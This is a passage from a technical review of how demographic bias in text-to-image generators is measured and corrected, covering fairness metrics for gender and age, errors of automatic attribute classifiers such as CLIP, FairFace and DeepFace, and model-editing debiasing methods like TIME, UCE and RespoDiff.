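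The even spread scores badly because the groups cover different numbers of working years. Of the 45 years, 30 fall between ages 31 and 60 and only four above 60, but parity would require a third of the people to be over 60. The group for children causes a similar problem. An image generator doesn't need correcting if it never draws a child as an electrician, but if a model drew no children and divided its images equally among the three adult groups in the last row, the absence of children alone would give it a deviation ratio of 0.33.

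These problems affect age much more than gender. Nearly any job could have a workforce that is half women and half men, but equal shares of every age group are often impossible. Comparing the images with each occupation's actual workforce would avoid this difficulty, but it requires data on the age distribution of each occupation, and the general form of the deviation ratio can only measure deviation from equal shares. Auditors can at least publish the estimated ages, or the share in each narrow age band, so that readers can regroup them.

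### When one group is missing

With three age groups, the deviation ratio also gives the same score to two different imbalances. In one set of images, half of the people are young, half are middle-aged and none are old. In another, two thirds are young, one sixth are middle-aged and one sixth are old. The old group in the first set is 1/3 below an equal share, and the young group in the second is 1/3 above it. Dividing by 2/3 gives 0.5 for both, although only the first set leaves out older people.

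A group can never fall further below parity than its own equal share, which is 1/C for C groups. The smallest deviation ratio that a set with a missing group can have is therefore

(1/C) / (1 − 1/C) = 1 / (C − 1)

With three groups, a score below 0.5 guarantees that all three appear, and a score above 0.5 can come only from one group having too many images. This threshold falls as the number of groups grows, so with nine age bands, a band can be absent at a score of 0.125.

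Most of the alternative scores have the same weakness. *LightFair* (2025), which tests a correction for gender, race and age, uses a score called Bias-O, the average difference between the shares of each pair of groups. For two genders, it equals the deviation ratio. For three groups, it equals two thirds of the gap between the largest and smallest shares, so its maximum is 0.67 and raw scores are hard to compare. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a Bias-O of 0.73 for gender and 0.54 for three racial groups, but as a proportion of its maximum, the race score is higher, at 0.81 compared with 0.73 for gender.

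Vardhana, Lolla and Biswas (2025), in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use a third score, the fairness discrepancy. It is the square root of the sum of the groups' squared distances from equal shares. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for equal target shares is

D = sum over all groups of p_c × ln(C × p_c)

where p_c is the share of group c and ln is the natural logarithm. D is 0 for equal shares and ln C when one group fills every image. The table compares the four scores for the two sets of images.

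| Score | Shares 1/2, 1/2, 0 | Shares 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | Maximum for three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation ratio | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Bias-O | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Fairness discrepancy | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Divergence | 0.41 | 0.23 | 1.10 |

Only the divergence gives the set without older people a worse score. The other three metrics do not, because the sets' distances from parity are the same size and differ only in sign.

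Vardhana and colleagues measured faces from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found a discrepancy of 0.317 for gender and 0.488 for age, which they grouped into young, adult and old. The maximum discrepancy is higher for age because it has three groups and gender has two. Dividing each score by its maximum gives 0.45 for gender and 0.60 for age, so age was still more skewed. A discrepancy of 0.488 means that one age group had between 69% and 73% of the faces, though the score does not show which one. Their correction lowered the age discrepancy to 0.272, which means the largest group had between 44% and 56% of the faces.

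Vardhana and colleagues' age result comes from images of generic faces rather than workers. For occupations, they reported deviation ratios only for gender. The age result therefore shows that the model has a strong default age, but not how that default changes between a teacher and an analyst.

### Women, men and age

Separate scores for gender and age can both be perfect when the images contain a strong stereotype. Suppose that a model asked for 150 managers draws 75 young women and 75 old men. Half of the people are women and half are young, so the deviation ratio is 0 for gender and 0 for age. There are four combinations of gender and age, and two of them, old women and young men, never appear. Scoring the four combinations as separate groups gives

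|0.50 − 0.25| / 0.75 = 0.33

Even this combined score understates the link between gender and age. In these images gender completely determines age, yet the score is only a third of its maximum. When the link is weaker, the score is close to what sampling noise alone would produce. If the model draws 50 young women, 25 old women, 25 young men and 50 old men, the combined score is 0.11, while a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.07 on average with 150 images. A direct comparison shows the link much more clearly. Of the women, 67% are young, compared with 33% of the men, a difference far too large to be chance.

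There is good evidence that gender and age are linked in these images. Women looked younger than men in almost all comparisons by Chakraborty and colleagues, but those prompts named the person's gender. *KG-FairDiff* covers neutral prompts and more recent generators, and scores gender, age and the two combined.

The test used 50 occupations and two prompts for each, one asking for an image of the occupation and the other for a smiling group of people who do it. Each generator made ten images per prompt, and FairFace sorted the faces by gender and into nine age bands. With equal shares as the target, the three divergences have a useful relation:

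combined divergence = gender divergence + age divergence + link between gender and age

The last term, called mutual information, is 0 if women and men have the same mix of ages and cannot exceed 0.69 with two genders. *KG-FairDiff* does not report this term, but subtraction gives it to within about 0.02. The table leaves out two OpenAI models because the paper prints identical figures for both in every column, which suggests a copying error.

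| Generator | Gender | Age | Combined | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Stable Diffusion Lightning | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.07 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2512 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 1.35 | 0.34 |
| Zimage | 0.00 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.00 | 1.39 | 1.49 | 0.10 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.00 | 1.72 | 1.81 | 0.09 |

If a set of images showed equal numbers of women and men, and of young and old people, a link of 0.02 between gender and age would mean that about 60% of the women and 40% of the men were young, or the reverse. A link of 0.34 would mean about 89% and 11%. Gender and age were therefore almost unrelated in Gemini 3 Pro's images and strongly related in Qwen's.

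The link between gender and age has no sign, so it does not show that the women were the younger group. It also combines all 50 occupations, so it could arise because Qwen draws young women as nurses and older men as chief executives, or because it draws younger women and older men within each job. Published shares for each occupation, gender and age band would show which group was younger and whether the difference occurs within occupations.

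Age and gender scores are not directly comparable, because the maximum divergence is 0.69 for two genders and 2.20 for nine age bands. Gemini 3 Pro scores 0.00 for gender and 0.81 for age, but most of its age score could come from the target, which gives equal weight to all nine FairFace bands. Three of those bands cover people under 20, and another covers those aged 70 and over, so a set of workers spread evenly over the ages 20 to 64 would still have a divergence of about 0.62. The same explanation does not work for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Its score of 1.72 is as concentrated as a set with only 1.6 equally common age bands, compared with 4.9 for the even spread.

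The perfect gender scores are partly a result of combining the occupations, because jobs shown mostly with women and jobs shown mostly with men cancel out. *KG-FairDiff* also calculates the distance from equal shares for each prompt and then averages it. For gender in Gemini 3 Pro, that average was 23 percentage points, a deviation ratio of about 0.46, while the combined images were only 1 point from parity. Some of the 23 points is sampling noise, because even a balanced model would average about 12 points with ten single-person images per prompt.

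Much of the age skew in Gemini 3 Pro's images ran one way across occupations, so it did not cancel out in the same way. On a similar measure with a maximum of 0.31, the model scored 0.19 for the average prompt and 0.15 for all images together. Part of this shared skew again comes from the absence of children and very old people, since an even spread without them would still score 0.10.

### Corrections that change age

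Because models link age to other attributes, correcting one attribute can change another. Kupssinskü and colleagues tested this with their own method, which steers each image away from a list of unwanted words during generation. They generated another 200 images of each occupation with the correction on, and the same two people labelled them without knowing which images had been corrected.

| Occupation | Attribute corrected | Young | Middle-aged | Elderly | Age deviation ratio |
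|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | Ethnicity | 68.5% → 26.5% | 31.5% → 72.75% | 0% → 0.75% | 0.53 → 0.59 |
| Nurse | Gender | 71.75% → 9.75% | 26.25% → 56.75% | 2% → 33.5% | 0.58 → 0.35 |
| Chief executive | Age | 1.25% → 87.5% | 43% → 12% | 55.75% → 0.5% | 0.48 → 0.81 |

The correction for firefighters targeted ethnicity and reduced the share of white people from 88.5% to 11.25%. It also made the firefighters look older, so the majority changed from young to middle-aged. Kupssinskü and colleagues describe this as a reduction in age bias, but the deviation ratio, calculated here from their percentages, rose slightly.

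Among nurses, the correction for gender reduced the share of women from 99.5% to 13%, and the share of elderly people rose from almost none to a third. This fits the pattern of men looking older than women, but part of the rise may have a simpler explanation. The list of unwanted words for nurses included "young female" as well as words such as "woman" and "lipstick", so the method was also steering away from youth. The list for firefighters contained only words about ethnicity and appearance, such as "pale skin" and "blonde", and none about age. The firefighters are therefore better evidence for the explanation Kupssinskü and colleagues favour, that the model's internal representation mixes these attributes together.

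For the images of chief executives, the unwanted words included terms for age, such as "elderly", "gray hair" and "middle-aged", and the method removed nearly everyone they described. The share of young people rose from about 1% to 87.5%, which made the age distribution more skewed than before. Kupssinskü and colleagues acknowledge that the images were still biased, but towards a different age group. The share of white people also fell, from 94% to 52.75%, although nobody had asked for that change.

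The rewriting method in *KG-FairDiff* instead adds details to the prompt that are meant to make the people more varied. With Qwen, it reduced the divergence for gender from 0.06 to 0.00 and for race from 1.49 to 0.90, but increased the divergence for age from 0.95 to 1.17. With Gemini 3 Pro, the separate scores for gender and age hardly changed, so the side effect would not have shown up in an audit that used only those scores. The combined score rose from 0.83 to 0.93, which means the link between gender and age grew from about 0.02 to 0.11. In the simple case with two equal age groups, this is like going from 60% of one gender and 40% of the other being young to about 73% and 27%.

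Users can also ask for an age directly, but this does not always work. Naik and Nushi added "junior" to several occupations and used an automatic classifier to label 250 images of each by age. The classifier labelled at least 10% of Stable Diffusion's junior electricians, plumbers and crane operators as over 60. Human labellers had put at least 98% of the same model's electricians in the 18 to 40 group when the prompt did not include "junior". Either the word "junior" made some electricians look older, or the classifier and the human labellers judged age differently.

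## Hand-labelled images and the errors of automatic classifiers

A deviation ratio is calculated from labels, so the attribute classifier's mistakes affect the score. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) measured such mistakes by comparing classifiers' gender labels for generated faces with labels from paid online workers. They used about 2,000 faces from Stable Diffusion and about 9,000 each from StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin. The latter two are generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator that produces faces without a prompt.

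Each Stable Diffusion prompt began with "A photo with the face of" and ended with one of four neutral phrases. CLIP was the classifier.

| End of the prompt | Women, human labels | Women, CLIP | Relative error | Δ, human labels | Δ, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| an individual | 18.6% | 20.3% | 9.14% | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| a human being | 26.2% | 27.7% | 5.73% | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| one person | 22.6% | 24.1% | 6.63% | 0.55 | 0.52 |
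| a person | 54.8% | 55.6% | 1.49% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The largest error, 9.14%, is relative to the share of women. CLIP's figure is 1.7 percentage points too high, which changes the deviation ratio by about 0.03. Sampling noise is larger, at about 3.4 points either way if each prompt had 500 images, but using more images reduces it without reducing a classifier's error. The wording of the prompt matters far more than either, since changing "one person" to "a person" raised the share of women by 32 points.

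The errors were larger for the GANs. According to the human labels, 64.2% of StyleGAN2's faces were women. A classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% estimated 61.0%, and one with 86% accuracy estimated 53.2%. With the weaker classifier, the deviation ratio falls from 0.28 to 0.06, so a clearly skewed generator looks almost balanced. Teo and colleagues point out that the fairness gain reported for one earlier correction method, 2.35%, is smaller than the 4.98% error of even the better classifier.

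### Correcting the shares

Their remedy, CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement), leaves the classifier alone and corrects the share it reports. Let p be the true share of women, a₀ the proportion of women that the classifier labels correctly, and a₁ the same proportion for men. The images labelled as women include the women it recognises, p·a₀, and the men it mislabels, (1 − p)(1 − a₁). The measured share m is therefore

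m = p·a₀ + (1 − p)(1 − a₁)

Collecting the terms that contain p gives m = p(a₀ + a₁ − 1) + (1 − a₁), so

p = (m − (1 − a₁)) / (a₀ + a₁ − 1)

The better StyleGAN2 classifier recognised 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men in its own validation test. It labelled 61.0% of the images as women. Correcting for its error rates gives (0.610 − 0.017) / 0.930 = 63.8%, close to the 64.2% that people counted.

For images that Stable Diffusion generated from the prompt "an individual", Teo and colleagues report that CLEAM changes the estimated share of women from 20.3% to 18.7%, compared with 18.6% in the hand labels. They also report that it cuts the relative error from 9.14% to 0.05%. The 0.05% may be a misprint, since 18.7% differs from 18.6% by about 0.5%. Their published accuracies for CLIP, 99.8% for women and 97.5% for men, give a corrected share of 18.3%, an error of 1.6%. The correction removes most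 of the error in either case.

Dividing by a₀ + a₁ − 1 also widens the margin of error, by a quarter if both accuracies are 90%. The method assumes that the generator draws at least some people of each gender, which is untrue for many occupations. If CLIP labelled 100 construction workers and found no women, the formula would put the share of women at −2.6%, because it assumes that CLIP mislabels a few men as women.

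### What errors do to the deviation ratio

The formula for m also shows how classifier errors affect the deviation ratio, which for two genders is |2p − 1|. Substituting m for p gives

2m − 1 = (a₀ + a₁ − 1)(2p − 1) + (a₀ − a₁)

If the classifier is equally accurate for both genders, the last term is zero. With a as the common accuracy,

measured Δ = (2a − 1) × true Δ

A classifier with 90% accuracy therefore reduces a true score of 1.0 to 0.8. Its errors shrink every score by the same factor, so the measured score is always too low, but the ranking of models stays the same.

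Unequal accuracy also shifts the result towards one gender. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 98% of women and 84% of men. A balanced model then appears to draw 57% women and scores 0.14, while a model that draws 41.5% women scores 0. The score is 0.96 if every image shows a woman but 0.68 if every image shows a man. Such a classifier can change the ranking of two models, and it can give a correction method a better score for overshooting balance or stopping short of it.

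### Accuracy depends on the images

*Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* compares seven automatic labellers with human labels for the same 6,000 images. Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 each generated 20 images for each of 100 prompts, 40 of which name professions. Two people labelled every image independently and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). The study's bias score is the deviation ratio for two genders, averaged over the prompts.

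All seven labellers recognised men more reliably than women. CLIP recognised women more reliably, according to the accuracies that Teo and colleagues used, which were measured on real celebrity photographs. Using accuracies measured on one kind of image to correct results for another may therefore shift those results in the wrong direction.

Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, found even larger differences. They gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium prompts that named a race and a gender, cropped the images to the face, and checked whether three classifiers returned the gender in the prompt. The table combines their results for prompts without further adjectives with those from the human-labelled images. Its last column gives the score that a perfectly balanced set would get from each classifier.

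| Classifier | Images | Women recognised | Men recognised | Δ of a balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Human-labelled images, three models | 90.2% | 97.5% | 0.07 |
| FairFace | Human-labelled images, three models | 88.3% | 98.7% | 0.10 |
| FairFace | Faces, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 96.8% | 98.9% | 0.02 |
| FairFace | Faces, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 99.8% | 100% | 0.00 |
| DeepFace | Faces, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51.1% | 99.6% | 0.49 |
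| DeepFace | Faces, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 76.5% | 100% | 0.24 |

DeepFace labelled almost half of the women generated by version 2.1 as men. FairFace labelled 96.8% of the same women correctly, so most of the errors came from DeepFace, though some of the faces may have looked male despite the prompt. DeepFace was least accurate for Black women, labelling only 32.5% of them as women.

DeepFace's accuracy also changed with the adjective in the prompt. It recognised 68.7% of the "happy" women from version 2.1 and 11.3% of the "unhappy" ones. A single accuracy figure therefore can't correct the results for a whole list of occupations if the image model gives them different expressions, such as smiling receptionists and stern judges.

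Newer images seem easier to classify. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tests classifiers on 1,832 faces from FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. CLIP classified gender correctly for 99.9% of them, FairFace for 99.7% and DeepFace for 92.7%. But the prompts stated the gender, as in "a group of three Black women", and the test excluded images in which the face detector found the wrong number of faces. Neutral prompts may produce more people whose gender is ambiguous, and some images show no face.

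### Vision-language models as labellers

CLIP always assigns one of the phrases it receives, even to a picture of someone's back. The question-answering model BLIP-2, which *DALL-Eval* uses, can leave an image unlabelled. In the comparison with human labels, BLIP-2 labelled only 64% of the readable images, but 96.6% of those labels were correct. Its bias scores were 3 to 6% too high, while CLIP's were 4 to 9% too low.

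Discarding uncertain images can do more harm than keeping them. One version of CLIP in the test ignored every image it classified with less than 90% confidence. It discarded 81% of the readable images and was right on 98.2% of the rest. Its score for Dreamlike was 0.80, which is 27% higher than the 0.63 from the human labels. It also ranked Dreamlike as more biased than Stable Diffusion 3, although Dreamlike was the least biased model according to the human labels. The filter left only about three readable images per prompt, so sampling noise probably accounts for part of the overestimate. Seshadri and colleagues used the same threshold, but on 500 images per prompt.

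An average score can be accurate despite errors on individual prompts. FairFace gave Stable Diffusion XL a score of 0.763, close to the 0.752 from human labels, but its result for a single prompt was off by an average of 0.09 on a signed scale from −1 to 1. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* proposes a combined tool that removes images without a clear face or with several people, crops the rest to the person, and uses CLIP to classify the person's gender. Its scores were within 1.3% of the human ones for all three models. The researchers designed it after studying the errors on these same images, so it still needs testing on new ones.

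### CLIP as both generator part and judge

Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder, and researchers often use CLIP to label the images these models generate. If CLIP associates "nurse" with women, that association could lead the generator to depict a woman and also lead the classifier to label an ambiguous person as a woman because of the scrubs. The deviation ratio would then be too high.

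The comparison with human labels gives little sign of this effect, since CLIP's scores were too low for all three models, but other errors could have outweighed it. A direct test would compare CLIP's labels for whole pictures with its labels for the faces alone for each occupation.

The overlap is greater when CLIP also guides a correction method. Gandikota and colleagues edit the model repeatedly. After each round, they generate test images, use CLIP to count the women and men, and stop editing a profession once its shares are within 5 percentage points of the target. CLIP then also labels the images for the final score. The method therefore aims for balance as CLIP measures it, and the final score can't show where CLIP's labels differ from those of human viewers. If CLIP recognises 90.2% of women and 97.5% of men, a set that it counts as half women is 54% women. The true deviation ratio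 would then be 0.08, which is small compared with the model's initial 0.67.

### DeepFace in the four-version comparison

DeepFace's errors matter more for Gupta and Brown's comparison of Stable Diffusion versions. When they checked 50 images, one of the two researchers agreed with DeepFace on 48. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could be from about 87% to 99%.

Gupta and Brown argue that only an implausibly large error in one direction could explain why 76.4% of their images showed men. Their check supports this for the overall figure, because even if DeepFace mislabelled 13% of all the images and every error was a woman labelled as a man, men would still make up about 63%.

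The check doesn't rule out that classifier errors produced their more surprising result, that men were also the majority, at 57.6%, in historically female jobs. Those jobs account for half of the images, so if the 4% error rate found in the check came entirely from women in those jobs being labelled as men, the share of men there would fall to about 50%. Doh and colleagues also measured an error in which women were labelled as men. With DeepFace's accuracies for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, CLEAM's formula would raise the share of women in historically female jobs from 42.4% to 55%.

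This is a rough estimate, because the images and versions differ. For example, the accuracies for version 2.1 would imply that more than 100% of that version's nurses were women, so DeepFace must have been more accurate on the nurses than on the cropped faces. If all the nurses were women, as hand-labelled tests of other Stable Diffusion images suggest, DeepFace classified 58% to 65% of them as women, depending on the version, which is between the two accuracies for women in the table.

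Gupta and Brown also ran DeepFace without enforcing face detection. By default, it stops with an error when it finds no face. With enforcement off, it analyses the whole picture and returns a gender anyway. They report that faces were detected in all their images, but DeepFace would have labelled every image even if it had found no face in some of them.

### Labelling by hand

These scores concern perceived gender, so human perception is the natural standard, but labelling thousands of images takes a lot of work. When researchers label their own images, as Vandewiele and colleagues did, their expectations can also influence the labels, though this matters little when the pictures are unambiguous.

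Agreement between labellers may partly reflect the bias they are measuring. For *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (2025), three researchers independently labelled people in images from DALL-E and FLUX. They mostly agreed, which they attribute mainly to the models drawing women and men in clear, stereotypical ways. They disagreed more often about FLUX's images, which were more varied. A correction that makes people look more varied could therefore make them harder to label, so researchers should recheck a classifier's accuracy on the corrected model's images.

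### Errors in estimated age

Age is harder to classify than gender. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, tested FairFace on photographs of real people before using it on 56,000 generated faces. It identified gender correctly for 97% of people, but its accuracy for age averaged 73% across three sets of photographs. Its accuracy for age was 86% on the set without children and adolescents.

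Most errors put a person in a neighbouring age group, such as 40 to 59 instead of 20 to 39. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern in generated faces whose prompts stated an age, and conclude that the errors tend to average out over many images. That is reasonable when the groups are similar in size, but not when one group is much larger than the others, because far more faces can then be wrongly moved out of that group than into it.

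Suppose a model draws only young adults and the classifier labels 20% of them as middle-aged. With three age groups, the measured shares are 80%, 20% and 0%, which lowers the deviation ratio from 1 to 0.70. Now suppose the model draws the three groups equally often. If the classifier labels 20% of the young and 20% of the old as middle-aged, and labels 10% of the middle-aged as young and another 10% as old, the measured shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. These errors raise the ratio from 0 to 0.10.

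For six of the eight models that Wei and colleagues audited, FairFace classified more than 80% of the faces as aged 20 to 39. Classifier error is unlikely to have created a skew this large and may have made it look smaller than it is. Narrower age groups lead to more misclassification because more faces fall near a boundary, so age labels are probably less reliable with the nine groups in *KG-FairDiff* than with the five that Wei and colleagues used.

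CLEAM handles only two groups. The same reasoning works for three or more, but instead of two accuracies the researcher needs a table of how often the classifier gives each label to each true group, and has to solve one equation per group. For age, someone would first have to establish the "true" group of a person who does not exist, and human labellers often disagree about that.

Errors in gender labels can also create a false link between gender and age. Doh and colleagues observed that "unhappy" women from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium looked older and wore less makeup than "happy" ones, and DeepFace recognised only 9.7% of the unhappy women as women. If a classifier tends to label older women as men, the people it labels as women will look younger on average, even if the generated women and men are the same ages.

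### Race and more than two genders

Some researchers avoid classifying certain attributes. Gandikota and colleagues published a deviation ratio for gender but not for race, because they considered automatic race labels too error-prone and thought that people also struggle to label race. They showed sample images instead, which can illustrate a change but not measure it.

Later evidence partly supports their caution. Human raters in a small study by Wei and colleagues identified White, Black and Asian faces with 89 to 97% accuracy but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces. FairFace reached 95.7% accuracy for race in the 2026 test on images from FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but that test used only four categories and left out Latino and Middle Eastern faces.

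Non-binary gender raises a different problem, because no particular appearance identifies a non-binary person. Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024), in *eXtended Multimodal Composite Association Score (xMCAS)*, tried to go beyond two genders without labelling individual images. Their score uses CLIP to compare pictures and names of occupations with pictures and words for men, women and non-binary people. One axis shows whether an occupation is closer to men or to women, and a separate axis shows how close it is to the non-binary examples. They combine the two in an angle:

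θ = arctan( similarity to non-binary examples / (1 − |male–female score| + k) )

The study tested DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2 using 752 images from each. When a prompt asked for a non-binary person, the images were stereotyped and closer to the female examples than to the male ones. The constant k, set to 0.0227, is meant to compensate for this.

The angle varied little between occupations. In Stable Diffusion 2, it was 0.43 radians for chief executive, 0.42 for engineer and 0.41 for nurse, although the male–female scores for these jobs ranged from 0.09 to −0.10. The non-binary axis also depends on how CLIP represents non-binary people. Mandal and colleagues present the score as a first step and note that they tested only two models with few images.

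xMCAS measures similarity, not the share of images that show each group, so it can't supply the shares that a deviation ratio needs. Adding a third gender category to the deviation ratio would also raise the same problem as the age groups. Parity would require a third of the images to show people who look non-binary, so a set with half women and half men would score 0.5 instead of 0.

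## Methods that lower the score, 2023 to 2026

Most methods for lowering the deviation ratio modify the trained model rather than the training images. Some change the weights that link words to pictures, and others add a signal inside the network each time it generates an image. The average gender score of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the WinoBias professions has fallen from 0.67 or 0.68 to 0.05 in a 2025 paper. Much of that drop is real, but the lowest scores are about as low as random variation allows, and the teams did not all use the same prompts.

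### Editing what a word adds to the picture

Orgad and colleagues developed TIME (Text-to-Image Model Editing), which changes the matrices that convert word vectors into keys and values in the cross-attention layers. These matrices make up 2.2% of the diffusion model's weights. To edit "CEO", the program takes the source prompt "a CEO" and the destination prompt "a female CEO", which names the less common gender. It then looks for new matrices that give the words of the first prompt the keys and values they have in the second. For the value matrix W, it minimises

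sum over words of ‖W′c_i − v_i*‖² + μ‖W′ − W‖²

Here c_i is the vector of word i in the source prompt, v_i* is the value of the same word in the destination prompt, and W′ is the new matrix. The second term penalises changes to the matrix, and μ sets the size of the penalty. The problem has an exact solution, so the method needs no training:

W′ = (μW + sum of v_i* c_iᵀ) (μI + sum of c_i c_iᵀ)⁻¹

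I is the identity matrix. The whole edit takes about 0.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

With a single word, the formula gives a weighted average of the old and new values:

W′c = (μ × old value + ‖c‖² × new value) / (μ + ‖c‖²)

If μ is small, "CEO" gets nearly the value it has in "a female CEO", while a large μ hardly changes the value. At some μ in between, about half of the random seeds produce an image of a woman. Orgad and colleagues searched for a separate μ for each profession, aiming for a deviation ratio below 0.1 on the prompt "A photo of a [profession]". They chose a μ of 0.01 for housekeeper and 1,000,000 for clerk.

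On five other prompts per profession, the average score fell from 0.57 to 0.28, though nurse still scored 0.83 and construction worker 0.78. The 0.28 average comes from 35 separate models, each edited for one profession. When the researchers edited all the professions in one model, the average was 0.48.

The edits interfere because, under the formula, changing the matrix for one word also changes the value of every other word, in proportion to the dot product of the two word vectors. Orgad and colleagues observed this between related jobs when an edit that produced more female software developers also produced more female CEOs.

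### Editing all the professions in one model

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from Gandikota and colleagues, reduces this interference by listing the words that should stay the same. It replaces the general penalty in TIME with a second sum:

sum over edited words of ‖Wc_i − v_i*‖² + sum over preserved words of ‖Wc_j − W_old c_j‖²

This problem has an exact solution too:

W = (sum of v_i* c_iᵀ + sum of W_old c_j c_jᵀ) (sum of c_i c_iᵀ + sum of c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

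The first sum in each bracket runs over the edited words and the second over the preserved ones. The target value for a profession is no longer that of "a female CEO" but a mixture:

v* = W_old (c_CEO + α₁ a_male + α₂ a_female)

The vectors a_male and a_female represent the words "male" and "female", and α₁ and α₂ set how much of each to add. The right amounts differ between professions, so the program finds them by alternating edits with CLIP counts of new test images. After each count, it moves professions whose shares are within 0.05 of the target to the list of preserved words. For the others, it sets α₁ and α₂ in proportion to the distance from the target and calculates new matrices. It repeats these steps until the edit list is empty.

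The published pseudocode subtracts the desired share from the current share when it sets α₁ and α₂. With a positive step size, this would increase the skew, so the sign is probably a misprint.

A share within 0.05 of one half means a deviation ratio below 0.10. In the final test, however, the average was 0.22, and only 10 of the 36 professions in the full results scored 0.10 or less. Some professions that started nearly balanced became less so, with counselor rising from 0.06 to 0.40 and writer from 0.15 to 0.31. The formula finds the best compromise between all the edited and preserved words, so putting a word on the preserved list limits changes to it but does not prevent them. The loop can also stop too early if a small set of images happens to look balanced.

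UCE's advantage over TIME is well supported, because Gandikota and colleagues tested both on the same professions, with 250 images each. The original model's gender score was 0.67. TIME lowered it to 0.44, TIME with a list of preserved words to 0.31, and UCE to 0.22. When they also used UCE to remove artists' styles and nudity from the same model, the score was 0.27.

### Adding a learned direction

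Li and colleagues leave all the weights unchanged and work on the picture instead of the words. The denoising network in Stable Diffusion 1.4 compresses its input and then expands it. At the narrowest point, the bottleneck, it represents the partly formed picture with 1,280 × 8 × 8 numbers. Earlier research had found that adding a fixed set of values to these numbers can change one feature of the picture, for example by adding a smile.

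To find such a direction for "female", the program generates 1,000 images from prompts such as "a photo of a woman". It adds noise to them and asks the network to predict that noise, but with the prompt "a photo of a person". The prompt no longer supplies the gender. The only thing that training can adjust is a vector d, which the program adds at the bottleneck:

d_female = the d that minimises the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, "a photo of a person", d)‖²

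This is the ordinary training loss with the network's weights frozen. The vector can reduce the error only by supplying what the prompt leaves out, so after 10,000 steps it represents "female". The researchers learn a "male" vector in the same way. When a user asks for a doctor, the program picks one of the two with equal probability and adds it at every generation step:

h ← h + d, where d is d_male or d_female, each with probability 1/2

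Here h is the content of the bottleneck. Both vectors come from images of people in general, so the method doesn't need a list of professions.

The average score was 0.17. Li and colleagues' learned directions did better than the published UCE results in 23 professions and worse in 13. The largest difference was for construction worker, which scored 0.06 with UCE and 0.80 with the learned directions.

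A short calculation explains the 0.80. Let s_f be the probability that the "female" vector produces a woman, and s_m the probability that the "male" vector produces a man. The share of women is then (s_f + 1 − s_m) / 2, and the deviation ratio is

Δ = |2 × share of women − 1| = |s_f − s_m|

If the "male" vector always produced a male construction worker, the "female" vector produced a woman only 20% of the time. For nurses, which scored 0.62, the "male" vector produced a man in about 38% of images if the "female" vector always produced a woman. Δ measures the difference between the two success rates, not how high they are, so the score would be 0 if both vectors failed 30% of the time.

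Seven professions account for most of the remaining skew: construction worker, hairdresser, housekeeper, receptionist, nurse, developer and secretary. The other 29 average 0.065.

### Keeping the rest of the picture the same

*RespoDiff* (2025) also adds a learned component at the bottleneck, but trains it by comparing predictions instead of reconstructing images. The program partly generates an image from the prompt "a person", then trains two modules in turn from that point.

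The first module should make the network respond to "a person" as it would to "a woman". Training minimises

‖ε("a person", with module 1) − ε("a woman", original network)‖²

where ε(...) is the predicted noise for the same partly formed picture. The second module limits side effects. With both modules active, training adjusts only the second one to minimise

‖ε("a person", with modules 1 and 2) − ε("a person", original network)‖²

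The two aims conflict, since one pushes the image towards showing a woman and the other keeps it close to what the original model would have drawn. A weight on the second loss sets the balance. In the fairness tests, each module is a constant that the program adds to the bottleneck. The finished method therefore has the same form as Li and colleagues' method, with one fixed vector for women, one for men, and a random choice between them.

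The average gender score was 0.14. The table compares different weights and gives two measures of quality. Prompt match is a CLIP score for how well images of the professions fit their prompts, and higher is better. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how much a set of generated images differs from real photographs, and lower is better.

| Version | Average Δ | Prompt match | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
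| Original model | 0.68 | 27.51 | 14.09 |
| Li and colleagues' directions | 0.17 | 26.61 | 23.59 |
| RespoDiff, weight 0 | 0.12 | 26.12 | 15.63 |
| RespoDiff, weight 0.5 | 0.14 | 27.30 | 14.91 |
| RespoDiff, weight 4 | 0.29 | 27.53 | 14.17 |

RespoDiff's clearest improvement over the earlier directions is in image quality. Its score ranges from 0.12 to 0.29 depending on one setting, so the difference between 0.14 and 0.17 is weak evidence of which method balances gender better. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, RespoDiff reduced the score from 0.72 to 0.26.

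A probable copying error in the quality figures weakens the evidence for using two modules. A version with a single module scored 0.16, but its three quality figures are identical to those of RespoDiff with a weight of 0. Two different versions are unlikely to match on all three.

### The published ranking

Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Plug-and-Play Interpretable Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, report the lowest average, 0.05. They train two small add-on networks, one for the text encoder's output and one for the partly formed picture. Each learns to reproduce the original model's representations of gender, race, age and safety concepts. During generation, the program adds the networks' representations to the original ones with adjustable weights.

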